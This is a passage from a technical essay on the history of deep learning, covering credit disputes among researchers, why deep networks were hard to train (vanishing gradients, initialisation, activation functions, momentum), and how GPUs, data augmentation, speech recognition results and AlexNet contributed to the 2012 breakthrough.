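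Vapnik remained sceptical of deep learning. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that, at a discussion that year, he acknowledged its impressive practical results but said that it and big data had the flavour of brute force. He later opened a lecture, reported in NYU Tandon's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture*, by saying that learning machines need smart ways of analysing data more than they need big data. He was describing how machines ought to learn, though, and his remark about brute force fits the usual explanation of why they improved.

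### Who deserves the credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group works at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, makes the strongest case for hardware. One section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) is titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" In 2010 his group reported that deep networks could break records with plain backpropagation and no pretraining. Starting the next year, its convolutional network DanNet, running on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests before AlexNet's victory. In a 2021 blog post titled *2011*, Schmidhuber writes that ReLUs and dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, helped AlexNet but weren't really required to win contests. In his view, the important step at the time was using GPUs to speed up known methods.

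He made his point about pretraining in the 2010 paper, when Hinton and LeCun still believed the opposite, so it doesn't rely on memory. LeCun told Mitchell that in 2012 nobody could get a neural network paper into CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, but the DanNet paper appeared there that year.

Schmidhuber has a stake in his explanation. If old algorithms only needed faster chips, most of the credit goes to the people who published them early and the people who sped them up, and he claims a place in both groups. Hinton has a stake in his explanation too, because if neural networks lagged for lack of data and computing power, he was right to persist with them.

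The dispute sharpened after the Association for Computing Machinery gave its Turing Award to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I*, called them the "godfathers of deep learning". Schmidhuber published a critique of the award in 2020. He credits Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis with backpropagation, and Kunihiko Fukushima with ReLUs (1969) and the basic convolutional design (1979). He regards dropout as a variant of a method Stephen Hanson published in 1990. He also complains that the AlexNet paper cited none of the original work on ReLUs, dropout or the convolutional design.

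The prizewinners accept part of this. Hinton told the writer Martin Ford that many people had invented versions of backpropagation before Rumelhart, and that he himself had received "too much credit" for it. But his slides from 2012 and 2015 list several inventors and leave out Linnainmaa. LeCun told Mitchell that Fukushima had built a network modelled on the visual cortex but had no backpropagation to train it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether credit should go to the first person to publish an idea or to those who made it work and persuaded others to use it. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton recalls guessing who would referee the 1986 article and explaining the work to him at length.

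Publication dates matter less for explaining the delay than for awarding prizes. If ReLUs had been in print since 1969 but hardly anyone used them in deep networks, a laboratory in 1990 still lacked them in practice. Schmidhuber could therefore be right about who came first but wrong that only speed was missing. DanNet won contests without ReLUs, which supports his claim about speed, but its best-known win was on traffic signs, where it misclassified only 0.56% of the images. ImageNet was a harder contest, and AlexNet's top-5 error there was about 15%, so other improvements had more room to matter.

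## Why deep networks were hard to train, and what fixed it

Two items on Hinton's 2015 list, the bad starting weights and the wrong activation function, had nothing to do with size. If he was right about them, Schmidhuber's explanation is incomplete. Whether he was right can be answered partly with mathematics, and experiments published between 2006 and 2013 cover much of the rest.

In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio and colleagues note that deep networks often do better on new examples than shallow ones with the same number of weights. They believe this is because each layer can combine the features of the layer below in many different ways. But *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) reports that when researchers added many hidden layers, gradient descent commonly slowed down until it seemed to stop. Such networks did badly even on their training examples, so memorising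 those examples was not the problem.

### The shrinking error signal

Sepp Hochreiter analysed the cause in a diploma thesis in Munich in 1991, and Hochreiter (1998), in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, gives the derivation. Take a chain with one unit in each layer. Backpropagation sends an error signal down the chain, and at every layer it multiplies the signal by two numbers. One is the weight of the connection. The other is the slope of the unit's activation function, meaning how fast the output changes when the summed input changes. Over ten layers this gives:

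signal at the bottom = signal at the top × (w₁ × slope₁) × … × (w₁₀ × slope₁₀)

The slope of a sigmoid is f × (1 − f), where f is the unit's output, so it is at most 0.25, reached when the output is 0.5. If all the weights are 1, passing the error signal back through ten layers multiplies it by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The weights in the lowest layer then change roughly a million times more slowly than those in the highest.

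Larger weights help only up to a point, because they also push the unit towards the flat part of its curve. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but with an input of 0.5 and nothing to offset it, the sum is 2, where the slope is about 0.105, so the signal still shrinks to 0.42 of its size. With a weight of 8, it shrinks to 0.14. Increasing the step size doesn't help, because it speeds up the top layers by the same factor. Real layers add up signals from many paths, which can make up for some of the loss if the weights are the right size, although paths with opposite signs partly cancel.

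Hochreiter was studying recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and feed their own activity back in at the next step. Over a hundred steps, a recurrent network behaves like a hundred-layer network with the same weights in every layer. In one of his tests, the last symbol of each sequence repeated the first, so the network had to store the first symbol while it processed the ones in between. A standard training method succeeded in up to 78% of runs with a delay of 4 steps, but failed in every run with a delay of 10, even after 5 million sequences. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design he had developed with Schmidhuber, has units that pass the error signal back at constant strength. With a delay of 100 steps, LSTM succeeded in every run after about 5,000 sequences.

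The difficulty also arose without the sigmoid. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, tried to make a single unit store one bit. The unit used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. If the unit's output feeds back into it with a weight above 1, the unit settles at a positive or negative value, and the sign stores the bit. In one experiment, the program only had to learn the first three inputs, and everything after them was random noise. Even so, training became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer.

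In their proof, a unit has to shrink small disturbances at every step to protect a stored bit from noise. But a small change in an early input is also a small disturbance, so its effect shrinks too, and almost no gradient remains to learn from. A system that stores bits this way can resist noise or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both. A faster computer can run more training steps, but it doesn't remove this trade-off. An ordinary layered network has an easier job because it doesn't have to hold a bit indefinitely. It only needs the factor at each layer to stay close to 1.

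### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Osindero and Teh presented a way to avoid the long chain of multiplications in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They trained the first layer alone to model the images, then used its outputs as training data for the next layer, and adjusted the whole network only at the end. While each layer was learning on its own, no error signal had to pass through the others.

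Their network for handwritten digits connected 784 pixels to layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with ten more units for the labels (*Explanation of the digit movies*). It had about 1.7 million connections, whereas Hinton (2005) says the algorithm he started from had trouble learning more than a few thousand parameters. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* reports a test error of 1.25% on MNIST, a standard collection of digits, although the method had no information about which pixels were next to each other.

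It was less clear why pretraining worked. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues found that it starts the network in a region from which further training leads to solutions that work better on new examples, as summarised in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010). On this account, pretraining mainly protects against memorising the training examples.

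Besides discouraging memorisation, pretraining probably supplied a usable set of starting weights. Glorot and Bengio cite experiments in which pretraining still helped when the supply of fresh examples was unlimited. Discouraging memorisation could not explain that benefit, since a network gains nothing from memorising an image it will never see again. They also cite a 2007 finding that training layer by layer with labels, without any pretraining on unlabelled data, gave better results than ordinary training. There might therefore be an easier way to get usable starting weights.

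### How large the starting weights should be

The right size follows from a short calculation about variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that a layer has n inputs, that its activation function leaves the sums unchanged, and that the weights and inputs are independent and average zero. The product of one weight and one input then has a variance equal to the weights' variance times the inputs' variance. Each unit adds up n of these products, so:

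variance of the output = n × variance of the weights × variance of the inputs

The signal keeps its size from layer to layer if the weights' variance is 1/n.

Small errors in this number compound from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has 100 inputs and the weights have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.01. The variance is then 0.0001, and multiplying it by the number of inputs gives 0.01, so each layer reduces the signal's standard deviation to a tenth. After ten layers, one ten-billionth of it remains. The rule gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for the weights, which preserves the signal. At 0.2, the signal doubles in every layer and is about a thousand times too large after ten.

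About half of ReLUs output zero at the start of training, which halves the average square of the signal. To compensate, the weights' variance has to be 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. For 100 inputs, that is a standard deviation of about 0.14.

The same rule applies to the error signal as it travels backward, except that n is now the number of units in the layer above. If neighbouring layers differ in width, no single variance suits both directions. Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise, 2 divided by the sum of the two widths. Until then, most people had drawn weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n), a third of what the rule requires. With one hidden layer, this shrinks the signal only by a factor of 1.7, so people who trained shallow networks had little reason to notice the mistake. After ten layers, the signal has shrunk by a factor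 of 243.

The calculation also shows that weight gradients don't necessarily vanish when the error signal does. A weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight, is the product of the signal entering the connection and the error signal at its far end. In a tanh network whose starting weights are too small, the forward signal shrinks on the way up and the error signal shrinks on the way down. These effects offset each other, so at the start of training every layer has gradients of about the same size. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to find this in their measurements before they derived it. The gradients become less equal as training goes on, especially with the old starting weights. In sigmoid networks they are unequal even at the start, because the outputs stay near 0.5 instead of shrinking towards zero.

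They tested the rule on networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They trained with 5 million updates on batches of ten images and chose the step size separately for each kind of network. One task used an unlimited supply of computer-drawn images of one or two overlapping shapes. The test errors with five hidden layers were as follows.

| Activation function and starting weights | Shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ImageNet photographs |
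| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid, old rule | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, old rule | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

On the shapes, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing among nine classes, which would give an error of about 89%. The new rule cut the tanh network's error by more than 40%. On photographs, the same changes gained only a few percentage points. After training on 90,000 small ImageNet pictures from ten categories, the best network still put two thirds of such pictures in the wrong category. Good starting weights made deep networks trainable but were far from enough to make them good at recognising photographs.

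The shapes task shows how much the amount of data matters once a network trains properly. With a fixed set of 100,000 images, the five-layer tanh network with the new weights had an error of 50.5%, compared with 59.5% for a support vector machine. With a continuous supply of new images, 50 million in all, the same network design had an error of 15.6%.

Early in training, the outputs of the sigmoid network's top hidden layer dropped to almost zero. With four hidden layers they eventually recovered, but with five they never did. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the lower layers, still random, gave the output layer nothing useful, so training suppressed their contribution by pushing the top hidden layer towards zero. A sigmoid unit's curve is flat where its output is near zero, so almost no error signal passes back through it, whereas a tanh unit's curve is steepest at zero, so it can recover.

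### Rectified linear units

A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 whenever its sum is positive, so along a path of active units the slopes no longer shrink the error signal, and only the weights change its size. But a unit with a negative sum has a slope of zero and blocks the signal entirely.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, tested this worry by comparing the ReLU with a smoothed version that never goes completely flat. On NORB, a collection of pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds, the smoothed version had a test error of 17.7%. The error fell steadily as they made its corner sharper, and the true ReLU had the lowest error, 16.4%. They argue that blocked paths do no harm as long as some units in each layer stay active.

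They also compared ReLU and tanh networks with and without pretraining on unlabelled images. Their largest collection, NISTP, has about 82 million distorted characters. Most of the networks had three hidden layers, but those for NORB had two.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanh, no pretraining | 1.57% | 52.6% | 36.5% | 19.3% |
| Tanh, pretraining | 1.16% | 50.8% | 35.9% | 17.7% |
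| ReLU, no pretraining | 1.43% | 50.9% | 32.6% | 16.4% |
| ReLU, pretraining | 1.20% | 50.0% | 32.9% | 16.5% |

On the two larger collections, NISTP and NORB, pretraining gave the ReLU networks no advantage. It still removed about a sixth of their errors on MNIST, which has only 50,000 training images. In another test on NORB, pretraining helped the ReLU network a lot when few of the images had labels, but the advantage disappeared as the share of labelled images rose. These results suggest that Hinton was right to argue for using unlabelled images when labels are few, and that ReLUs and more labels together removed the need for pretraining.

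The same thing happened with text. Glorot and colleagues had 10,000 restaurant reviews with star ratings and 300,000 without. A three-layer ReLU network was typically wrong by 0.83 stars without pretraining and 0.75 stars with it.

These networks had only two or three hidden layers, though, so there were few slopes to multiply together, and the experiment gives little information about networks of ten layers or more. It shows that ReLUs make training easier, but not that sigmoid or tanh networks can't be trained.

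### Curvature and momentum

Martens offered a different diagnosis in 2010. He thought deep networks were hard to train because the error changes quickly in some directions and very slowly in others, like the height of the ground in a long, narrow valley. Suppose the valley curves 10,000 times more sharply across its floor than along it. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough not to bounce between the walls, so each step covers only about a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance along the floor. Progress is so slow that the program seems to have reached the bottom.

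Newton's method, a classical alternative, divides the step in each direction by the curvature in that direction, which corrects the imbalance. But for a million weights, it needs a table of a trillion numbers. Martens used a technique that computes the table's effect on any one direction without constructing the table, using about as much computation as one extra gradient. He applied it to the deep autoencoders from Hinton and Salakhutdinov's 2006 article, and without pretraining he got better results than theirs.

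Martens concluded that bad local optima, which Hinton still blamed in his 2012 course, exist but are not a serious threat to a strong optimization method. But he had also used a new kind of starting weights, so his success didn't show how much the treatment of curvature had contributed.

Three years later, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, separated the two. Hinton was one of the colleagues. They kept Martens's starting weights and replaced his elaborate method with gradient descent plus momentum, a technique that Boris Polyak published in 1964. Momentum keeps a running velocity for every weight:

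new velocity = μ × old velocity − step size × gradient

new weight = old weight + new velocity

If the gradient keeps pointing the same way and μ is 0.99, the velocity builds up to 100 times an ordinary step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, as it does across the valley, the contributions largely cancel. For a valley with a curvature ratio of 10,000, Polyak's theory predicts that momentum cuts the number of steps about a hundredfold. The best results came from Yurii Nesterov's variant, which measures the gradient where the velocity is about to carry the weights, and so corrects an overshoot sooner.

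The test used three autoencoders with between 7 and 11 layers. Without momentum, the training error was 0.48 on drawings of curves and 36.4 on faces. With Nesterov's variant of momentum, it fell to 0.074 and 7.7, close to the 0.058 and 7.5 from an improved version of Martens's method. Sutskever and colleagues reported only training errors because they wanted to know whether the networks could learn at all.

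Momentum could not make up for the wrong starting weights. Halving the weights raised the error from 0.074 to 16, while doubling them raised it only to 0.083. The earlier arithmetic explains the difference. Each sigmoid unit had 15 connections to the layer below, with weights of variance 1. Because the sigmoid's slope is never steeper than 0.25, a layer preserves at most √15 × 0.25, or about 97%, of the error signal. With the weights halved, it preserves at most 48%, so less than a thousandth of the signal is left after ten layers.

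This result also weakens Hinton's claim that earlier networks used the wrong activation function. These were plain sigmoid networks, and they trained well at depths where earlier ones had failed. Olivier Chapelle and Erhan had already found in 2011 that gradient descent from Glorot and Bengio's starting weights, using tanh units, could beat the pretrained 2006 result on an 11-layer autoencoder. Bad starting weights seem to have been the more serious of the two faults Hinton named.

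Recurrent networks followed the same pattern. On an addition task with sequences of 80 steps, a network of 100 tanh units with carefully scaled starting weights gave a wrong answer 39% of the time without momentum and 0.025% with it. The 1994 proof is still correct, but many people had taken it to mean that gradient descent was almost useless for such tasks. In his thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever attributes part of the earlier failures to flawed random starting weights.

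### Fixes for larger and deeper networks

Dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012, addresses a different problem, the tendency of large networks to memorise their examples. It randomly switches off units during training, which stops them from relying too heavily on one another and makes memorisation less likely. Researchers could therefore train bigger networks on the same amount of data. The textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning combines dropout with convolutional layers, GPU training, artificially altered copies of the images and a vote among several networks. The combined system classifies 9,967 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits correctly.

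Starting weights only guarantee well-sized signals at the start, because training soon changes the weights. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, rescales each unit's sums over every batch of examples to keep their average and spread suitable throughout training. Residual connections, introduced the same year, add a layer's input to its output. If a layer computes F(x), the next one receives x + F(x), so the slope is 1 plus the slope of F. Even when the slope of F is close to zero, the error signal passes back through the layer nearly unchanged. Bengio and colleagues cite a 50-layer residual network as the most common version of the most popular design for computer vision. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also uses residual connections.

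Batch normalisation and residual connections explain why networks kept getting deeper after 2012, but they came too late to explain that year's success. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues wrote that ReLUs and residual connections had made pretraining much less relevant for making deep networks trainable. Pretraining remains very important because it lets large models learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text.

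### What these experiments would have cost in the 1990s

None of the fixes that made deep networks trainable without pretraining needs much computing power. Changing the range of the starting weights adds no computation during training. A ReLU takes less computation than a sigmoid because it doesn't require an exponential, and momentum adds one stored number per weight. The ideas weren't especially new either. Momentum dates from 1964 and ReLUs from 1969, and by 1998 LeCun and others had shown that sigmoids slow learning because their outputs don't average zero. Researchers studied momentum in neural networks in the 1990s but lost interest because theory predicted that the noise of small batches would cancel its benefit. Sutskever and colleagues point out that this theory applies to the last stage of training, close to a solution, and that deep networks spend most of their training time before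 that stage.

Finding out that the fixes worked took more computation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each example, two to compute the output and four to work back through the network. By Moravec's figures, a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS in 1990 and 500 MIPS in 1998. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, which overstates the speed of the older machines, single training runs at full speed would have taken roughly these times.

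| Experiment | FLOP | 1990 | 1998 | GPU of 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical small digit network, five hidden layers of 100 units | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 39 hours | 5 minutes | under 1 second |
| Recurrent network of 2013, 80-step task | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 9 months | 13 hours | 24 seconds |
| Shapes network of 2010, five hidden layers of 1,000 units | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 48 years | 5 weeks | 25 minutes |

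The small network in the table trains on 7,000 digits of 16 by 16 pixels, about what LeCun's group had, and goes through them 50 times. A researcher in 1990 could have used it to compare two sets of starting weights in less than a week. The comparison would probably not have impressed anyone, because even with 50,000 digits, switching from sigmoids with the old starting weights to tanh with the new ones only reduced the error from 2.21% to 1.64%, and convolutional networks with few layers already read digits well enough to sell. The shapes task, on which the starting weights made a large difference, was not feasible in 1990 and barely feasible in 1998.

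Recurrent networks are the best argument that ideas were missing, because a 1998 computer could have trained one overnight. Some groups also had faster equipment. Bengio and colleagues recall that Tony Robinson and Nelson Morgan's group used special chips to make neural networks competitive in speech recognition. But someone would first have had to find the right settings. Trying each of the seven momentum settings from 2013 with four step sizes takes 28 runs, or more than two weeks on the 1998 machine for a single task. On the GPU it takes about eleven minutes. Slow computers therefore held back the ideas as well, because each wrong guess took so long to test.

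Computing power could also replace some of the ideas, up to a point. Schmidhuber's group broke records in 2010 with plain backpropagation on GPUs, and Glorot and Bengio's tanh networks did almost as well on photographs with the old initial weights as with the new ones. With five hidden layers, poor initial weights slow training but don't necessarily ruin it. With ten or more, the losses from layer to layer multiply so much that no realistic increase in speed makes up for them, so the old methods needed more than faster machines.

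LSTM is an example of a good idea that needed more computing power and data. It solved the vanishing gradient problem for recurrent networks in the 1990s, when researchers tested it on the computers of the time, using networks with about 10,000 weights. It became a standard tool for speech recognition and translation only in the 2010s, when researchers could train versions with millions of weights on large collections of recordings and text.

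## Experiments that changed some ingredients and held others fixed

Between 2009 and 2012, several groups ran old kinds of network on much faster machines, or trained new kinds on the same data their rivals used. Researchers have since rebuilt an old network with modern means. Few of these experiments changed only one ingredient, so the table sorts them by what changed.

| Experiment | Data | Computing power | Methods |
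| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-by-layer training, 2009 | same | 12 to 72 times faster | same |
| Handwritten digits, 2010 | same digits, deformed anew in every pass | about 40 times faster | old |
| Small photographs, 2011 | same, with and without shifted copies | 10 to 60 times faster | mostly old |
| Telephone speech, 2012 | same 309 hours as the older system | more | deep network replaces part of the older system |
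| ImageNet contest, 2012 | nearly the same as rivals, far more than in the 1990s | two GPUs | mostly old, plus ReLUs and dropout |
| Digit network of 1989, rebuilt in 2022 | same amount, then seven times as much | about 3,000 times faster | old, then modern |
| Confused words, 2001 | up to a thousand times the usual amount | more | old |
| Photographs, 2017 | 10 million to 300 million | more | same |

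### Old methods on graphics processors

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, sped up Hinton's 2006 method, which trains a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, by moving it from an ordinary dual-core processor to a GPU. They changed almost nothing else. Training became 12 to 72 times faster, with the biggest gains for large layers. For the largest layer, which had 45 million weights, training on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the ordinary processor.

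Published networks of this kind had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Raina and colleagues could train one with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks. They measured running times, so the comparison shows that much bigger networks had become practical, but not that they were better.

Reaching this speed required limiting data transfers to and from the GPU. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds on their system, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on the calculation, and the rest was spent moving the numbers to and from the GPU. They therefore kept all the weights in the GPU's memory and sent training examples in large batches.

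A year later, Schmidhuber's group measured errors as well. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked why nobody had trained very big plain networks on the MNIST digits. Their networks used tanh units and ordinary backpropagation, without convolution, pretraining or momentum. A GPU made the training about 40 times faster.

| Units in the hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Training time on the GPU |
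| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, 500 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best earlier result, 0.39%, came from a more complicated method with pretraining. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may be "more important than advances in algorithms and software".

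I would give more of the credit to the data than they did.

Before every pass, the program slightly rotated, slanted and stretched each of the 60,000 digits, and added wobbles that imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a hand. The network was therefore rarely trained on the same image twice. Glorot and Bengio's tanh network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on undeformed digits, had an error of 1.64%. With deformed digits, even the smallest network had an error of 0.49%, and using nine times as many weights reduced it only to 0.35%. The networks differed in other ways too, but the deformed copies probably account for most of the improvement.

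Deformed copies are unusual data because nobody has to collect them. Making them takes computing time and some human knowledge about which changes leave a digit's meaning intact. For example, Cireşan and colleagues rotated 1s and 7s only half as far as the other digits because the two look alike.

The starting weights also suited the network better than they appear to. The group drew every weight from between −0.05 and 0.05, apparently without adjusting the range for layers of different width. For a unit with 1,000 inputs, that range gives the weights 83% of the variance needed to keep a signal's size constant. Their slightly stretched tanh, with a slope of 1.14 at zero, makes up the difference, so a small signal grows by about 4% per layer. With the older practice of drawing weights from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, the signal would have shrunk by about a third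 per layer. "Plain backpropagation" therefore worked in a nine-layer network partly because the weights happened to suit layers of that width.

At a fortieth of the GPU's speed, the best network would have needed about six months to train. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that late-1990s processors were at least 20 times slower still, so training would have taken at least ten years. But their networks got below 1% error within two hours on the GPU, or a little over two months on a late-1990s processor. A patient laboratory could have had that result before 2000 if it had thought of deforming the digits and chosen suitable weights, but the record would have taken too long.

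Bigger computers existed in the 1990s, and by the 2000s many laboratories had clusters of ordinary machines, but these were little help with backpropagation. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights after each small batch, and the next step needs the new weights, so computers in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another. A GPU reduces this waiting because its hundreds of processing cores are on one chip and have fast access to the same memory. Neural networks in, say, 2005 could therefore use only part of the total computing power available.

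### Convolutional networks and the contests of 2011

The same group then moved to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues report that their GPU program ran 10 to 60 times faster than a well-optimised version for an ordinary processor. They used some of that speed to vary one thing at a time on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. All the networks below had eight hidden layers.

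| Training photographs | Filters per convolutional layer | Test error | Time for one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| as they were | 100 | 28.9% | 93 seconds |
| shifted by up to 5% | 100 | 20.3% | 111 seconds |
| shifted by up to 5% | 200 | 19.9% | 248 seconds |
| shifted by up to 5% | 300 | 19.5% | 532 seconds |
| shifted by up to 5% | 400 | 19.5% | 875 seconds |

Adding shifted copies of the photographs removed almost a third of the errors and made each pass a fifth longer, whereas going from 100 filters to 400 removed less than one error in twenty and made each pass eight times longer. The copies clearly helped when there were only 5,000 training photographs per category. Many people had believed that convolutional networks hardly needed them, because these networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image.

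NORB, the collection of toy pictures, gave a different result. Its training set shows only five toys of each kind, and the networks learned these quickly but did badly on new ones. Adding a fixed, hand-designed filter that picks out contrast cut the error from 4.7% to 2.5%. The same kind of filter had little or no effect on digits and made the results on CIFAR-10 slightly worse. Human design therefore helped only where it made up for too little variety in the training data.

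Speed also affected how much researchers could trust their results. Cireşan and colleagues trained the best NORB network 100 times from different random weights, and the error ranged from 1.7% to 3.7%. At about five passes per run, the 100 runs would take about 12 days on a GPU and about two years on an ordinary processor, so earlier researchers often had to judge a design by one or two runs.

According to Schmidhuber, the four contests that the group won in 2011 and 2012 were on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and cancer detection in large images. Contests are useful evidence because every entrant gets the same examples. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the nearest rival network in the traffic sign contest made three times as many errors as the group's entry, and the best method without a neural network made six times as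 many. The group's entry misread 0.56% of the signs, and people misread about twice as many (1.19%, or 1.16% in Schmidhuber's later account).

That nearest rival was also a convolutional network, from LeCun's team, so the difference between the two can't come from the data or the basic idea. Part of it probably came from training many networks and averaging their answers, an old technique that uses more computing power to improve accuracy. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, measured how much it helps. On MNIST, 35 networks had an average error of 0.44% individually and an error of 0.23% when combined. Each network took almost 14 hours to train, so the whole set took about 20 days of GPU time. On CIFAR-10, combining eight networks reduced the error from 17.4% individually to 11.2%.

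Labels were also plentiful in a collection of Chinese characters, which had about 939,000 training images in 3,755 categories. The network had an error of 6.5%, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method, which first reduced each image to designed features. One pass through the data took 3.4 hours on the GPU, and training without the GPU would have taken more than a year.

Cireşan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary processor in 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from 1991, and that using a GPU added another factor of 50 to 100. Together, these give a speedup of three to six million times, which agrees with Hinton's later statement that computers had been "millions of times too slow".

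### Speech recognition in 2012

Speech recognition offers a cleaner test of a change in method. A typical recogniser used a hidden Markov model to track which sounds can follow which, and a Gaussian mixture model to score how well each short stretch of audio fitted each sound. The mixture model did this by adding up many bell curves. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brings together results from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, where researchers had replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network.

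Both kinds of system learned from the same 309 hours of recordings from Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations. The older one got 27.4% of the words wrong, and the one with a seven-layer network got 18.5% wrong. A combination of older systems got 18.6% wrong, but it needed about 2,000 hours of recordings, more than six times as much data, and adjustments for individual speakers.

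Size doesn't seem to explain the difference. By a rough count from the published settings, the older mixture model had about 29 million parameters and the network about 45 million. Hinton and colleagues argue that a mixture model uses its parameters inefficiently, since each bell curve learns from only a small fraction of the recordings, while most weights in a network learn from nearly all of them. However, the mixture model's training was much easier to spread over a cluster, so for years it could use large computers that were of little use for training the network.

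Pretraining contributed less than the researchers had expected in 2009. On Switchboard it lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. On the small TIMIT collection, a six-layer network had an error rate of 22.4% with pretraining and 23.4% without it, which was still lower than the record of 24.4% that Hinton's students broke in 2009.

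The network also depended on the methods it replaced. It was trained on recordings in which the older system had labelled the sound at each moment, and it improved when researchers took the labels from a better recogniser. They also found it crucial to have the network distinguish thousands of variants of each sound according to its neighbours, a technique speech researchers had developed for the older models. The 33% drop in errors is a fair measure of what the network added to a 2012 recogniser, but a network in 1990 would have had a much weaker system around it.

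### ImageNet and AlexNet

Li's earlier collection, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 pictures, which she had checked herself over a few months. For ImageNet she started from WordNet, a database that organises 140,000 words. She kept the nouns for visible, countable things, which left about 22,000 categories, and planned to find candidate pictures with Google's image search. People would then have to confirm what each picture showed. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this.

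According to Understanding AI, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures. The contest that began in 2010 used a subset with 1,000 categories. A laboratory in 1990 could hardly have built such a collection at any price, because it required millions of photographs that were already online, a way to search them and a worldwide supply of cheap labour.

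This data was not enough by itself. Support vector machines won the first two contests with top-5 errors of about 28% and 26%, and the runner-up in 2012 also had about 26%. All three systems had more than a million labelled photographs to learn from, as did AlexNet, which reached 15.3%.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional. It trained for five to six days on two GPUs made for computer games, and went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. At six operations per connection for each photograph, training took roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A typical AI program in 1998, with 500 MIPS available to it, would have needed about 26 years to do the same amount of computation.

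The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on extra photographs from the full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's photographs gave an error of 16.4%, and a single such network had an error of 18.2%. Even the single network was eight percentage points ahead of the runner-up, so neither the averaging nor the extra photographs explain the victory.

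Krizhevsky and colleagues also removed or changed some ingredients to measure what each contributed. The table shows the rise in top-1 error, which is how often the network's first guess is wrong.

| Change to the network | Rise in top-1 error |
| --- | --- |
| one of the middle layers removed | about 2 points |
| half as many filters, so that it fits on one GPU | 1.7 points |
| no rescaling of each unit's output by its neighbours' outputs | 1.4 points |
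| no random changes to the colours of training photographs | over 1 point |
| no overlap between the patches that a pooling layer summarises | 0.4 points |

On the photographs from the 2010 contest, for which the correct answers were public, AlexNet's top-1 error was 37.5%, about eight percentage points lower than the best earlier method's. No single change in the table accounts for more than a quarter of that lead. The effects can't simply be added together, because each was measured with the other ingredients still in place.

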